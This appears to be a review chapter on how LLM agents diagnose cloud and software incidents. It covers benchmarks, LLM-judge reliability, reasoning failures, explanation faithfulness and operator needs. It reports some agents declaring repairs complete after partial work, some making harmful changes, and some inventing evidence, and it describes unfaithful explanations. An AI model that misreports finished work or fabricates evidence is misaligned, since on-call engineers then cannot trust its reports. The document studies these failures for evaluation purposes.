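For the benchmark, Tran and colleagues collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause and asked eight language models for a diagnosis. They checked 125 root causes from each of three models by hand. GPT-4.1 was right 34 times, a version of DeepSeek-R1 33 times and Qwen3-32B 32 times, for an overall accuracy of 26.4%. Only seven of the 375 answers matched the recorded cause precisely.

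These results are far below the 65 to 87% that Bi and colleagues measured for language models on 90 incidents. The models in CloudIR-Bench saw only a title and a short summary, with no logs to query, and had to describe the cause instead of naming a component.

The newest model in the benchmark, GPT-5.2, had lower ROUGE-L scores for root causes than GPT-4.1 on the reports from all five sources. Its diagnoses may have been worse, or it may only have used different words. The researchers did not check its answers by hand. The BLEU scores are even harder to interpret, because the best of five suggestions often has a lower average score than the first suggestion alone, which is impossible under the paper's definition.

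### Comparing meanings instead of words

BERTScore is meant to detect when two texts express the same idea in different words. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and the score measures how closely the lists from the two texts match. For example, "routing" can count as similar to "load balancer".

However, an answer can be similar in meaning to the correct diagnosis and still be wrong. GPT-4.1's BERTScores for root causes in CloudIR-Bench were around 80 out of 100, although only 27% of the answers that the researchers checked were right. BERTScore was also misleading for comparing suggested fixes. The researchers judged 49 of GPT-4.1's 125 fixes correct and only 28 of Qwen3-32B's, but Qwen3-32B had the higher BERTScore on three of the five sources. GPT-4.1 had the higher ROUGE-L score on all five.

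*MedMeta* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which language models summarised medical studies. Six model set-ups received the real studies or versions with negated findings, which led to false conclusions. BERTScores were 0.835 to 0.855 for the real studies and 0.840 to 0.845 for the negated ones. Similarly, a diagnosis that the database caused a problem could score about the same as a diagnosis that it did not.

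### Building and checking a language-model judge

A language-model judge can do more than measure similarity. It can identify a load balancer change as a change to traffic routing and distinguish it from a database error. Tran and colleagues decided against using one because such judges tend to score their own output higher, may lack specialist knowledge and can give different scores on different runs.

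Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) dealt with some of these problems in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* by giving their judge a narrower task. They used GPT-5 to label 16 kinds of reasoning failure in the investigations of six other models. The researchers knew the location and type of the true fault in each test, so software could compare them with the model's answer, and the judge did not have to decide whether a diagnosis was correct.

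The researchers first read 30 investigations and drafted a list of failures. In each of seven rounds, the judge and a person then labelled 20 new investigations in parallel, and the researchers used the results to improve the definitions and instructions. By the last round, the definitions and instructions needed only minor changes.

The instructions break the judge's work into small checks. For example, to label a piece of evidence as invented, the judge has to search the supplied alerts up to three times, then quote the model's claim and write "NO MATCH FOUND". A person can check that label with a text search. The judge also knows the true fault, but it must not label a failure only because the model's diagnosis was wrong.

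The final judge labelled 3,073 investigations. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 30 of these, and the paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The correction can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% agreement but a kappa of 0.59.

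A kappa of 0.92 is very high, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it measures agreement between the two researchers or between them and the judge. If it measures agreement between the researchers, it shows that people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the judge does. The researchers also reviewed investigations that the judge had already labelled, and those labels may have influenced their own if they could see them. A stronger check would have people label a fresh sample without seeing the judge's answers, then report agreement for each kind of failure.

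### Judging whether a diagnosis is right

Language-model judges seem to agree with engineers less when they grade whole diagnoses. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, tested this on 12 software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. For each failure, a diagnostic tool produced three possible causes and a timeline of events. Two engineers and two language models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated these diagnoses using the same written scale and the known fix.

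One engineer accepted at least one proposed cause in nine of the 12 cases, and the other in four. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in five and Claude Sonnet 5 in nine. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which falls below 0 when raters disagree more than expected by chance.

| Pair of raters | Correctness of causes | Usefulness of timeline | Clutter in timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 and engineer 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
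| Engineer 1 and GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.14 |
| Engineer 1 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.63 | 0.35 | −0.51 |
| Engineer 2 and GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Engineer 2 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 | −0.07 | −0.43 |

On correctness, the judges' scores matched each engineer's ratings at least as closely as the engineers' ratings matched each other. But the engineers agreed so little that this is a low standard. On usefulness and clutter, the engineers' ratings matched each other much more closely than they matched either judge's scores. Both judges rated the timelines as less cluttered than the engineers did, perhaps because a language model can read irrelevant lines with less effort. These figures cover only 12 timelines, but they are a reason not to use a judge to decide how much detail an engineer on call needs.

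Claude Sonnet 5 and the first engineer accepted a cause in exactly the same nine cases, though they gave the same score to only 28% of the individual causes. Claude had written the causes it was grading, so bias toward its own output may explain some of its generous scores.

Many judges also depend on a reference, which can be wrong. *Diagnosing Robotics Systems Issues with Large Language Models* (Herrmann, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to extract reference causes from resolved support tickets at the robot maker ABB. A judge then scored other models' diagnoses by their similarity to these references. Ten experts reviewed a sample and considered the reference correct or possibly correct in only 49% of cases. A judge would therefore have marked some correct diagnoses as wrong for differing from a faulty reference.

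For individual diagnoses, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with the experts' scores. This rose to 0.34 where the experts accepted the reference, close to the correlation of 0.32 between experts. Across the full test set, the judge ranked the models in the same order as the experts. But on the smaller sample the experts had seen, it ranked their third-placed model first. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that a judge can help compare models but can't replace experts, especially on individual diagnoses.

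Newer automatic judges have done better in other fields. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests how language models plan experiments, a judge's scores on single answers correlated with experts' scores at 0.59 and 0.72, compared with 0.65 between experts. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a group of judges agreed with panels of medical experts better than a second set of human panels did, although the second set rescored only 30 cases. Nobody has shown similar agreement for on-call diagnoses, where experts often disagree.

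### Known biases

Judges can respond to features of an explanation unrelated to its correctness. Most of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that some judges that read both images and text change their preference when the same two answers appear in the opposite order.

Two other biases matter particularly for diagnoses. According to *CARE* (2026), earlier research found that judges give too much credit for citations, numbers and a confident tone, even when these are irrelevant. A judge might therefore overrate LogPrompt's explanation of the supercomputer failure, which cited many harmless exceptions. *BiasScope* (2026) reports that judges tend to overlook faulty reasoning when the conclusion is right. In the expired certificate example, a judge might approve an explanation that correctly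 names the payment service but blames a harmless release.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily remove these biases, since the judges may share them. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer grading instructions made judges agree more with each other but not more with people.

### What a judge is fit for

An automatic judge that scores too high can still rank tools correctly. Suppose it passes 90% of correct diagnoses and 30% of wrong ones. A tool that is right 60% of the time gets a pass rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. One that is right 70% of the time gets 72%. Both rates are too high, but the better tool is still ahead. Similarly, in *AuthTrace* (2026), a test of answers to questions about an author's writings, one judge's scores were 10.5 percentage points higher on average than another's, but both ranked the systems in the same order.

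The ranking can be wrong if the judge is more lenient with one tool than another. If the weaker tool writes longer and more confident explanations, the judge might pass 50% of its wrong diagnoses instead of 30%. Its pass rate would then rise to 74%, above the better tool's.

Judges are therefore safest for comparing versions of the same tool during development, as long as the style of the explanations stays similar. They can also label specific faults that a person can verify, as in Riddell and colleagues' study, or select suspicious diagnoses for engineers to read. They are poorly suited to approving a single diagnosis during an outage or deciding whether an explanation is useful.

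For published results, engineers should grade a random sample of each tool's diagnoses without seeing the judge's scores. Comparing their grades with the judge's gives estimates of *t*, the share of correct diagnoses that the judge passes, and *f*, the share of wrong ones that it passes. If the judge's overall pass rate is *r*, the tool's accuracy is about (*r* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). For the weaker tool with the persuasive style, this gives (0.74 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50), or 60%, which is its true accuracy. The correction needs a new sample whenever the judge or the tool's style of explanation changes, and it is unreliable when *t* and *f* are close.

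## How do plausible but wrong explanations arise?

A model investigating an incident may lack the records it needs and invent a cause, mistake a symptom for the fault, or settle on the first cause that seems to fit. It can also name the right cause without having found the evidence for it. These explanations can look much like sound ones, and the X-ray experiments showed that readers often miss the difference.

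### Inventing a cause when data is missing

The report that the model received didn't mention the load balancer change that stopped file uploads at Google, so the model could only guess at the cause. The most accurate answer would have been that the report didn't identify a cause, but the benchmark required one. Tran and colleagues attribute most errors in their tests to invented information and faulty reasoning, which they blame on sparse reports and a lack of outside evidence. Asking for several causes can add to the problem. Riddell and colleagues required three for every incident and noticed that models often gave a second or third with little to support it.

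An agent that can search the records may still miss the ones it needs. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) tested the language model GPT-5.2 on OpenRCA, a public collection of recorded failures. Each case contains about 2 GB of records from a 30-minute period, far too much for the model to read, so software first selected the measurements that crossed a threshold.

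In one case, a shopping-cart service kept resending network packets. The software picked out 253 abnormal measurements for the service, but none of them showed the resending. The measurement for resent packets had crossed its threshold only on a machine that did not host the service. The agent blamed this machine and gave an overloaded disk as the reason.

Agents can also create misleading evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing cloud failures, describes how an agent that tests a connection on the wrong port may cite the failed connection as a symptom of the incident. The connection did fail, so an engineer checking the explanation needs to find out what caused the failure as well as confirm that it happened.

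### Missing data or faulty reasoning?

Gopal and Krishnan tried to find out how many errors came from missing data. After their agent had diagnosed 70 cases, they gave a second agent the right answers and asked it to build a chain of evidence from the records to each answer. They counted the original error as a gap in reasoning if the second agent succeeded, and counted the data as ambiguous if it found no such chain. They did this separately for the failed component, the type of fault and when the fault began.

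| | Right | Gap in reasoning | Ambiguous data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Type of fault | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

On this count, 120 of the 130 errors were gaps in reasoning. But the second agent had seen the answers, which makes it much easier to find a chain of evidence leading to them. Even if the same records supported a different answer equally well, the agent would still have counted the case as a gap, so ten is the minimum number of ambiguous results. Two reliability engineers checked a sample of 30 judgements and mostly agreed with them, but they had seen the answers too. A fairer test would give engineers the same records without the answers and count the faults they identify.

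In one case, an agent left out of its notes the number that would have identified the faulty service. A shipping service was reading far too much from disk, and the records showed 2,410 MB of reads, but the agent wrote only "very large fs reads" (fs is short for file system). It kept the exact figure for the checkout service, 15.52 MB, which is about 155 times smaller, and then blamed that service.

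The agent also seems to have lacked information about what each fault looks like. Gopal and Krishnan used the audits to write rules about which measurements distinguish one fault from another, then tested the rules on 78 cases from a second installation of the same system. The number of fully correct answers rose from 11 to 28.

### Mistaking a symptom for the cause

When one service fails, the services that depend on it often produce more abnormal measurements than the failed service itself. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, gave agents different sets of tools for diagnosing 375 failures in three test systems. In one case, a network delay slowed a railway-booking system's authentication service. One tool correctly ranked this service as the most likely cause. Another tool, which sorts measurements by how abnormal they are, put the payment service's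 memory use first. The agent found nothing wrong with the authentication service's processor or memory, so it concluded that a problem elsewhere was slowing that service and named the payment service as the cause.

How abnormal a component looks can be a much better clue in one system than in another. When the agent chose the most abnormal component over the diagnostic tool's suggestion, it was right 79% of the time in an online shop but only 5% in the other two systems.

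When agents fail, it is rarely because they never came across the right component. In the runs where Qwen3.7-Plus, the strongest model in the study, named the wrong location, it had considered the right one in 84 to 95% of cases, depending on its tools. Luo and colleagues count a service as considered if it appears anywhere in the agent's thoughts or queries, so these figures don't show how often the agent had identified the right service as the cause and then rejected it. Two of the three systems have only 12 and 15 services, so an agent that glanced at each one would have considered them all.

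Better evidence is that the agent would have been more accurate if it had always accepted the diagnostic tool's first suggestion. With only the diagnostic tools, it replaced a correct suggestion with a wrong answer in 4.2% of runs and a wrong suggestion with the correct answer in 2.7%. When it could also use the tools that analyse measurements, these figures rose to 9.3% and 3.8%, so the extra evidence mostly gave it more reasons to reject correct suggestions.

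Timing can also mislead, even though a cause has to come before its effects. Gopal and Krishnan originally instructed the agent to favour the component whose problems began earliest, and the agent dismissed the overloaded shipping service because its problems started later. On the second set of cases, without the new rules about faults, removing this one instruction raised the number of fully correct answers from 11 to 19 and reduced the median error in the start time from 700 seconds to 34.

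Gopal and Krishnan suspect that the instruction failed because the test faults were so close together. Many of the 30-minute windows began with the remains of the previous fault, which the agent mistook for the start of the new one. This was a single run without a significance test, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Faults may be further apart in a real service, which would make the earliest problem a better clue.

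### Stopping at the first cause that fits

Some wrong explanations begin with a person's guess. In one of the failures that Seegers and colleagues studied at Volvo, a driverless truck was supposed to stay off a steep ramp edge but drove onto it in some test runs. The person who reported the problem had noticed the truck briefly exceeding its speed limit and blamed the speed control. But the truck's software looked for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, so briefly going too fast had switched the search off and the truck no longer detected the edge.

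A single agent with access to all the records proposed three causes, all following the reporter's theory. Seegers and colleagues also tested a group of agents in which only one saw the theory. The others saw the observation that the truck had gone too fast but not the claim about why that mattered. One of those agents found the real defect, although the system ranked it third.

Hiding the reporter's theory from every agent would have been a mistake. In another of the 12 failures, only the agent assigned to examine the theory produced a hypothesis that both of Volvo's engineers rated fully correct.

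Once an agent has a theory, further research may only strengthen it. One of Luo and colleagues' tools collects observations that support a suspected cause. When agents used it on a wrong cause, they kept that cause 83% of the time. Collecting supporting observations is a poor way to test a theory, because a component affected by a fault will usually have plenty of abnormal measurements even if it didn't cause the fault.

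A useful check has to give different results depending on which theory is right. For example, if a memory shortage in the payment service were slowing authentication, logins that never involve payments should be unaffected. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), which studied agents that run scientific experiments, suggests that models struggle to work out such predictions. The agents could interpret a single piece of evidence and revise their theories, but they could pick out the decisive observation from a full record only after the researchers told them what each competing cause predicted. The experiments were simplified and did not involve computer services, but the same weakness would explain why the agent in the railway-booking case never ruled out the payment service.

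### Sixteen kinds of reasoning failure

Riddell and colleagues studied these errors on a much larger scale. They ran 48,000 simulated investigations of 300 faults in two test systems, which took 228 days of computing time. Six language models received alerts about each fault and had to give three possible causes. Each answer included a location, a type of fault and the path the fault had spread along.

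The researchers compared three workflows. In the simplest, the model received all the alerts and a map of the system and answered immediately. In ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and querying the map. In plan-and-execute, it wrote a plan first and revised it as results came in. One of the six models could not use tools, so it ran only in the simplest workflow.

Their GPT-5 judge then labelled a sample of the investigations for 16 kinds of failure:

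| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; putting an effect before its cause; claiming an unsupported causal link; relying on too little evidence; fixing on one theory too early; using invalid logic; contradicting itself |
| Root cause analysis | Misreading a metric; blaming the component that reported a symptom; blaming one copy of a program without evidence that singles it out; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
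| Procedure | Keeping a claim after evidence contradicts it; treating imagined query results as real; speculating at length; repeating steps without progress; making arithmetic errors |

Four failures were most clearly associated with wrong diagnoses: fixing on one theory too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a claim after evidence contradicted it. When the judge found one of these failures, the model was less likely to have included the right cause than in runs without that failure, by at least 15 percentage points and at least 45% in relative terms.

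These are associations, so they don't show that the failures caused the wrong answers. A hard incident could make a model both repeat itself and give a wrong diagnosis. Two failures, relying on too little evidence and blaming the component that reported a symptom, were more common when the answer was right. This is probably because each investigation had three answers, and the whole investigation received a failure label if the second answer was weak, even if the first was right.

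The four clearest warning signs all concern how the model searched. An engineer who checks every fact in an explanation could catch invented evidence, but would not notice if the model had ignored the alternatives.

The workflows also affected how believable the answers were. These are the results for one model, Llama 3.3, on the smaller system:

| First answer | Immediate answer | ReAct | Plan-and-execute |
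|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a possible path for the fault | 45% | 62% | 72% |
| Gives the right location and type of fault | 25% | 27% | 23% |

A path counts as possible if its components are connected on the map, whether or not the fault took that path. Exploring the map made the model much better at describing possible paths, but hardly changed how often its diagnoses were right. An engineer who judged the diagnoses by whether the path was possible would have trusted the plan-and-execute answers most, although they were right least often.

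The accuracy figures from Riddell and colleagues are out of date, because newer models have overtaken all six that they tested. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download, because many companies want to keep incident data on their own machines. The best of them gave the right location and type of fault in its first answer in 31% of cases on the smaller system and 3.5% on the larger one. However, GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-Plus and the Claude Sonnet 5 agent at Volvo all made some of the same mistakes as the older models.

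### How often agents are right

Measured diagnostic accuracy in 2026 depends heavily on what counts as a right answer. Some benchmarks grade the repair instead of the diagnosis. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an hour to fix each of 20 faults in running applications. A repair passed only if the application stayed healthy under traffic and the fix lasted, for example through a restart.

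| Test | What the agent had to get right | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | The failed service, as first choice | 85.4% |
| Luo and colleagues | The type of fault, from five possible types | 49.0% |
| *Cloud-OpsBench* | The root cause | 76% |
| Seegers and colleagues | A file that the real fix changed, among three hypotheses | 10 of 12 |
| Gopal and Krishnan | Every detail requested, on the second set of cases | 42.3% |
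| Fu and colleagues | A safe and lasting repair | 64.3% |

Results for the commercial tools vary just as much, from Diviner finding the exact cause in 45% of scorable incidents to Devin repairing every fault in SREGym.

Agents are generally better at locating a fault than at identifying its type. When Qwen3.7-Plus had the full set of tools and found the right service, it named the right type of fault only 55.7% of the time. It tended to label memory and disk faults as processor faults, because both commonly overload the processor. An engineer who believed this diagnosis might add processing power to a service with a failing disk.

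The repair score doesn't measure how well an agent diagnoses incidents. In 1,638 of Fu and colleagues' runs, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, but only 59% of these runs passed. Some agents stopped before the application had recovered, and others went on to make a harmful change. In another 595 runs, the agent carried out only part of the solution, yet it declared the work complete in 549 of them. Engineers therefore have to check an agent's claim that an incident is over as carefully as they check its diagnosis.

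### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can also give the right answer without making a check that the answer depends on. In Kubernetes, a service finds the programs that should receive its traffic by looking for a matching label. If somebody mistypes the label, the traffic doesn't reach those programs. In one case from *Cloud-OpsBench*, an agent correctly diagnosed such a mismatch but never compared the two labels.

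Agents often seem to reach the right diagnosis without sound evidence. Fu and colleagues note that *Cloud-OpsBench* reports an accuracy of 0.76 but a score of only 0.38 for evidence closure, which reflects whether the agent checked the decisive evidence. At least half of the right diagnoses may therefore have lacked that check. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for finding faults in data pipelines, calls a right answer without sound evidence a "lucky guess" and notes that a newer version of OpenRCA also found many of them.

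Calling a correct diagnosis "lucky" may be unfair in some cases. An experienced engineer might infer a label mismatch after ruling out everything else, and would usually be right. To separate skill from luck, researchers could create two faults with similar symptoms and see whether the agent's answer changes with the fault. Whether the agent was skilled or lucky, an explanation that presents the mismatch as observed is misleading, because the agent only inferred it.

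Sometimes an explanation identifies the right location but describes the defect incorrectly. In three of the 12 failures at Volvo, the tool named a file or module that the real fix changed, but neither engineer accepted its account of the defect. An engineer who followed one of these explanations would look for the wrong bug, although in the right part of the code.

### Does the explanation describe the model's reasoning?

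An explanation can be correct and cite real evidence without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Researchers often test faithfulness by changing something and seeing whether the answer and explanation change with it. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) describes two early examples from 2023. Turpin and colleagues altered questions in ways that affected models' answers, and found that the models' stated reasoning didn't mention the alterations. Lanham and colleagues measured how much a model's stated reasoning determined the answer that followed it.

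Researchers could test on-call diagnoses the same way, by running an agent twice on the same records and, for the second run only, adding a note to one ticket that blames the database. If the note changes the diagnosis but the explanation cites only log entries, the explanation is unfaithful, even if every entry is real.

Tests that look only at an explanation's text are much weaker. *Catch Me If You Can* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gave a very small model an average faithfulness score of 4.32 out of 5. An explanation earned points for sharing words with the question, containing the answer, repeating words from one step to the next, and using words such as "because", so it could earn full marks without having affected the answer. The model's answers exactly matched the reference only about 1% of the time, although the abstract gives its accuracy as over 70%.

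Gopal and Krishnan's experiment provides some accidental evidence that stated reasons can be faithful. The agent's stated reason for rejecting the shipping service was that the service's problems began later. When they removed the instruction to favour early problems, the agent's answers on the second set of cases changed considerably, so timing had been influencing its choices. This supports the stated reason in general, but doesn't prove that timing was decisive for the shipping service.

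Explanations of another system's decisions can be just as unreliable. Raval and colleagues tested three older language models on 20 cases each from a simulated power grid, using a prompt that presumed the action was right. The models justified wrong actions in 80 to 95% of cases.

### Does faithfulness matter if the engineer can check the facts?

The repair itself often doesn't depend on whether the explanation is faithful. The engineer at the online shop could renew the expired certificate whether or not the model had used its date to make the prediction.

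But an engineer can only check what the explanation includes. *JustDiag!* (2026) argues that operators also need to see which alternatives a system considered, which contradictions remain, and whether it stopped because it had solved the case or because it could get no further. The paper's system keeps a structured record of these as it works. Such a record can expose some unfaithful explanations, such as one that says the agent compared two labels when the record contains no such query. Like Diviner's list of queries, though, the record can't prove why the agent chose its answer.

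Faithfulness also affects how much weight an engineer should give to a diagnosis that is hard to check. Suppose the people who report incidents are right about the cause half the time, and an agent that never sees their theories is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they blame the same thing one time in five. They will agree on the right cause in 40% of incidents (0.5 × 0.8) and on a wrong one in 2% (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2), so when they agree, they are right about 95% of the time.

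If the agent adopts the reporter's theory, the agent and the reporter always agree but are right only half the time. The agent could still support the theory with real measurements, as it could have done with the truck's excess speed, and the engineer could confirm every one of them. To avoid counting one guess as two opinions, the engineer needs to know whether the agent saw the theory before it started work. The tool's software can record that without relying on the agent's account.

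## What makes an explanation usable during an incident?

During an outage, an engineer on call has little time to check a diagnosis, even if the tool carefully recorded its investigation. A usable explanation lets the engineer tell within a few minutes whether the diagnosis is right. Much of the field evidence on how to write such explanations comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Their analysts also sort alarms under time pressure, but they usually decide whether an alarm is real rather than how to repair a service.

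### What do operators lack?

Security analysts often judge an alarm correctly without knowing what caused it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases from the centre's records. For each case, the analysts had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and write down why. They had 30 minutes in total and could use all their normal tools, which did not include AI.

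The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83%), but an analyst who dismissed every case would have scored 67%, because four of the six cases were false alarms. The analysts gave reasons for 57 of their 60 right decisions, but only 22 of those reasons (39%) identified the actual cause.

| Case | Right decisions (of 12) | Valid reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for security weaknesses | 12 | 8 |
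| Permitted traffic from developers | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | 9 | 2 |
| Unstable Wi-Fi connection | 9 | 3 |
| Quarantined malicious script | 10 | 4 |

(The paper's breakdown by case adds up to 23 valid reasons, one more than its total.)

The scheduled scan was the easiest case to explain because the asset database, a record of the organisation's devices and their roles, listed the machine as a scanner. Eleven analysts recognised the developers' traffic as harmless, but only one could explain that a firewall rule specifically allowed it. Some admitted that it had just felt normal. An analyst who dismisses traffic because it feels normal might also dismiss an attacker's imitation of it.

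The connectivity check involved 31,518 log entries. Many analysts wrote about how regular the traffic was but ignored the web address it went to, which Windows uses to test internet connections. A table in the paper lists this case as a false alarm, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because that machine should never have sent such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts judged only 54 of the 72 cases correctly, or 75%.

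Afterwards, analysts often blamed missing information. Nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the asset database, but they had not found it in time. The three analysts with the best explanations had compared several log fields and looked devices up in the database, while those with the weakest explanations tended to rely on a single field. Even an analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations.

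The study covers one centre and six hand-picked cases, and Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. Still, a prediction alone would mostly have repeated what these analysts had already worked out. They would have gained more from a tool that found the firewall rule or the scanner's database entry and displayed it next to the alarm.

### What do operators ask for?

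*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 248 security analysts and interviews with 24 about explanations of AI-generated alerts. The interviewees' preferences depended on their role. Junior analysts, who sort incoming alerts, wanted a short summary, any known signs of an attack and a recommended next step. Analysts who investigate incidents wanted related alerts linked into one sequence of events. Senior analysts, who search for hidden threats, wanted to see how the model worked and how uncertain it was, but only four interviewees were in this group.

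Few interviewees mentioned using feature importance charts during live work. One said that "diving into deep algorithm explanations slows me down". Rastogi and colleagues recommend a short explanation by default, with more detail on request.

These preferences don't establish that the preferred explanations lead to better decisions. The participants were also willing to accept less accurate predictions if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. That is risky, given that the clinicians preferred the most misleading explanations of X-rays. Rastogi and colleagues do report that explanations adapted to each role cut the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes in a pilot, but this is weak evidence because they don't describe who took part or how they ran it.

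In the interviews for *ARGUS*, a Kubernetes diagnosis tool, four of the six on-call engineers found its messages too dense to read under stress. Each message gave the alert's severity and meaning, then the root cause, a longer account of how the fault had spread, the evidence, a summary table and recommended fixes. One engineer realised during the interview that they always scrolled down to the summary first and then went back to the top.

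The engineers asked for one or two sentences at the top, readable in ten seconds. They also wanted the names of affected components to stand out or link to the relevant data, and they disliked reading the cause twice in different words. The two who did not complain either read these messages very often or read them only after the incident. A test with relaxed readers could therefore miss these problems.

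Recommended fixes are harder to get right than layout. Junior security analysts asked for next steps, but all six on-call engineers questioned, with some reason, the fixes that ARGUS proposed. In tests with ten deliberately introduced faults, ARGUS identified the cause every time, but its advice failed the graders' standard in two cases. One list of actions was too vague to carry out, and another included a command for a registry that did not hold the relevant program.

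Recommending a check as the next step is safer than recommending a repair, because an unnecessary query wastes a minute, while the wrong repair may prolong the outage.

### Evidence in a familiar form

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest field study of these questions. Over 14 months in a university's security centre, two doctoral researchers worked as analysts and built an AI assistant. The assistant queries the centre's logs and outside databases of known threats, then drafts the report that an analyst files when closing a ticket. For the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use it on real alerts. Six of them used it on a total of 108 tickets, and three of the six accounted for 100 of those.

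At first hardly anyone used the assistant. It presented its query results as text, and the analysts didn't trust them even when they were correct. One insisted on repeating every query by hand. The analysts' own reports always included screenshots of the pages they had consulted, so the researchers had the assistant open the page behind each query and attach a screenshot of it.

In the four weeks before the assistant began including screenshots, analysts used it on only three tickets. Afterwards they used it on 105 tickets and kept at least some of its screenshots in 95 of them. By the last four weeks, they were using it for 48% of the centre's tickets. There was no comparison group, and the analysts were getting used to the tool, so the screenshots may not account for the whole increase. But the researchers noticed a change in the analysts' attitude as soon as the screenshots appeared.

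A screenshot is quicker to trust than a sentence because the language model can't invent it. The software captures the page from its source, and the model in use could produce only text. In one ticket, the model invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any query result. The address looked just like a real finding, and the analyst discovered the mistake only by asking where it had come from.

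But a genuine page can still be irrelevant. In another ticket, the alert linked to a description of a known malicious program as background reading. The assistant looked up the program and reported it as if it were on the affected computer. A screenshot of that page would have been authentic without showing that the computer had the program.

Layout also seemed to matter. Partway through, the researchers offered a second set of instructions that changed only how the report was arranged. Analysts could also write their own instructions. Banstola and colleagues measured how much of each draft's wording survived in the final report:

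| Instructions | Tickets | Median share of wording kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38 | 69.8% |
| New layout | 15 | 94.2% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

A report that an analyst wrote from scratch would score about 50% on this measure, because it would mention the same addresses and names as the draft. The new layout did not change how the assistant investigated, so better evidence can't explain the layout's higher score. But the analysts chose which instructions to use, so differences between people or tickets may explain part of it. A draft that already follows the analyst's preferred format also needs less editing, whether or not it is easier to understand.

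### What reuse and time savings measure

The analysts reused some or all of the assistant's text in 98 of the 108 tickets (91%), but kept its verdict in only 67% of tickets and its recommendation in only 69%. They deleted the recommendation from the other 34 tickets, usually while keeping most of the text.

The analysts' local knowledge explains some of their disagreement with the assistant. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from one rule that detects tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. Tunnels can be suspicious in a company, but the analysts knew that students at this university set them up all the time. That information was not in any system the assistant could query.

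High reuse is good evidence that the assistant's drafts suited the work, but it doesn't show how accurate they were, because the analysts read each draft before deciding and nobody independently investigated the same tickets.

The evidence on time is weaker. The centre had no record of how long tickets took by hand, so the researchers relied on estimates that the analysts had given before they started using the assistant. These are the figures for the three heaviest users:

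| Analyst | Median time with assistant | Estimated time by hand | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 min | 10 to 20 min | About half |
| A3 | 7.6 min | About 15 min, up to an hour if unfamiliar | About 40% |
| A5 | 20.6 min | 8 min if routine, 20 to 30 min if complex | 10 min per ticket |

Banstola and colleagues conclude that the assistant saved these three analysts 30 to 50% of their time. The measured times include interruptions, so the real saving could be larger. But analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant and may have picked ones it handled well. A5 appears to have saved time only if most of the tickets were complex. The result comes from a single centre, where the people who built the tool worked alongside those who used it.

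### Exact figures from the logs

Screenshots work well when the evidence fits on one page. In a large service, the evidence may be a pattern across millions of log entries, and a screenshot of a few entries proves little. *Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that summarises such patterns in figures an engineer can check.

Log-Insight first sorts log entries into failures and successes, using rules from the engineers who run the service. For every value in every field, such as a server address or a program version, it then calculates how common the value is in each group. It flags a value *v* if both of these conditions hold:

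*P*(*v* | failure) > 0.01

*P*(*v* | failure) / (*P*(*v* | success) + *ε*) > 3

The value must appear in more than 1% of failures and be more than three times as common in failures as in successes. The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero when the value never appears in a success.

In one incident, one version of the client program appeared in 26.5% of the failures and one server address appeared in 15.3%. Neither appeared in any of the successes. The report reproduces these figures exactly and lists the log patterns behind each suggested cause, so an engineer can run the same count in the log database. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues say this takes less than 30 seconds, but they don't report timing anyone.

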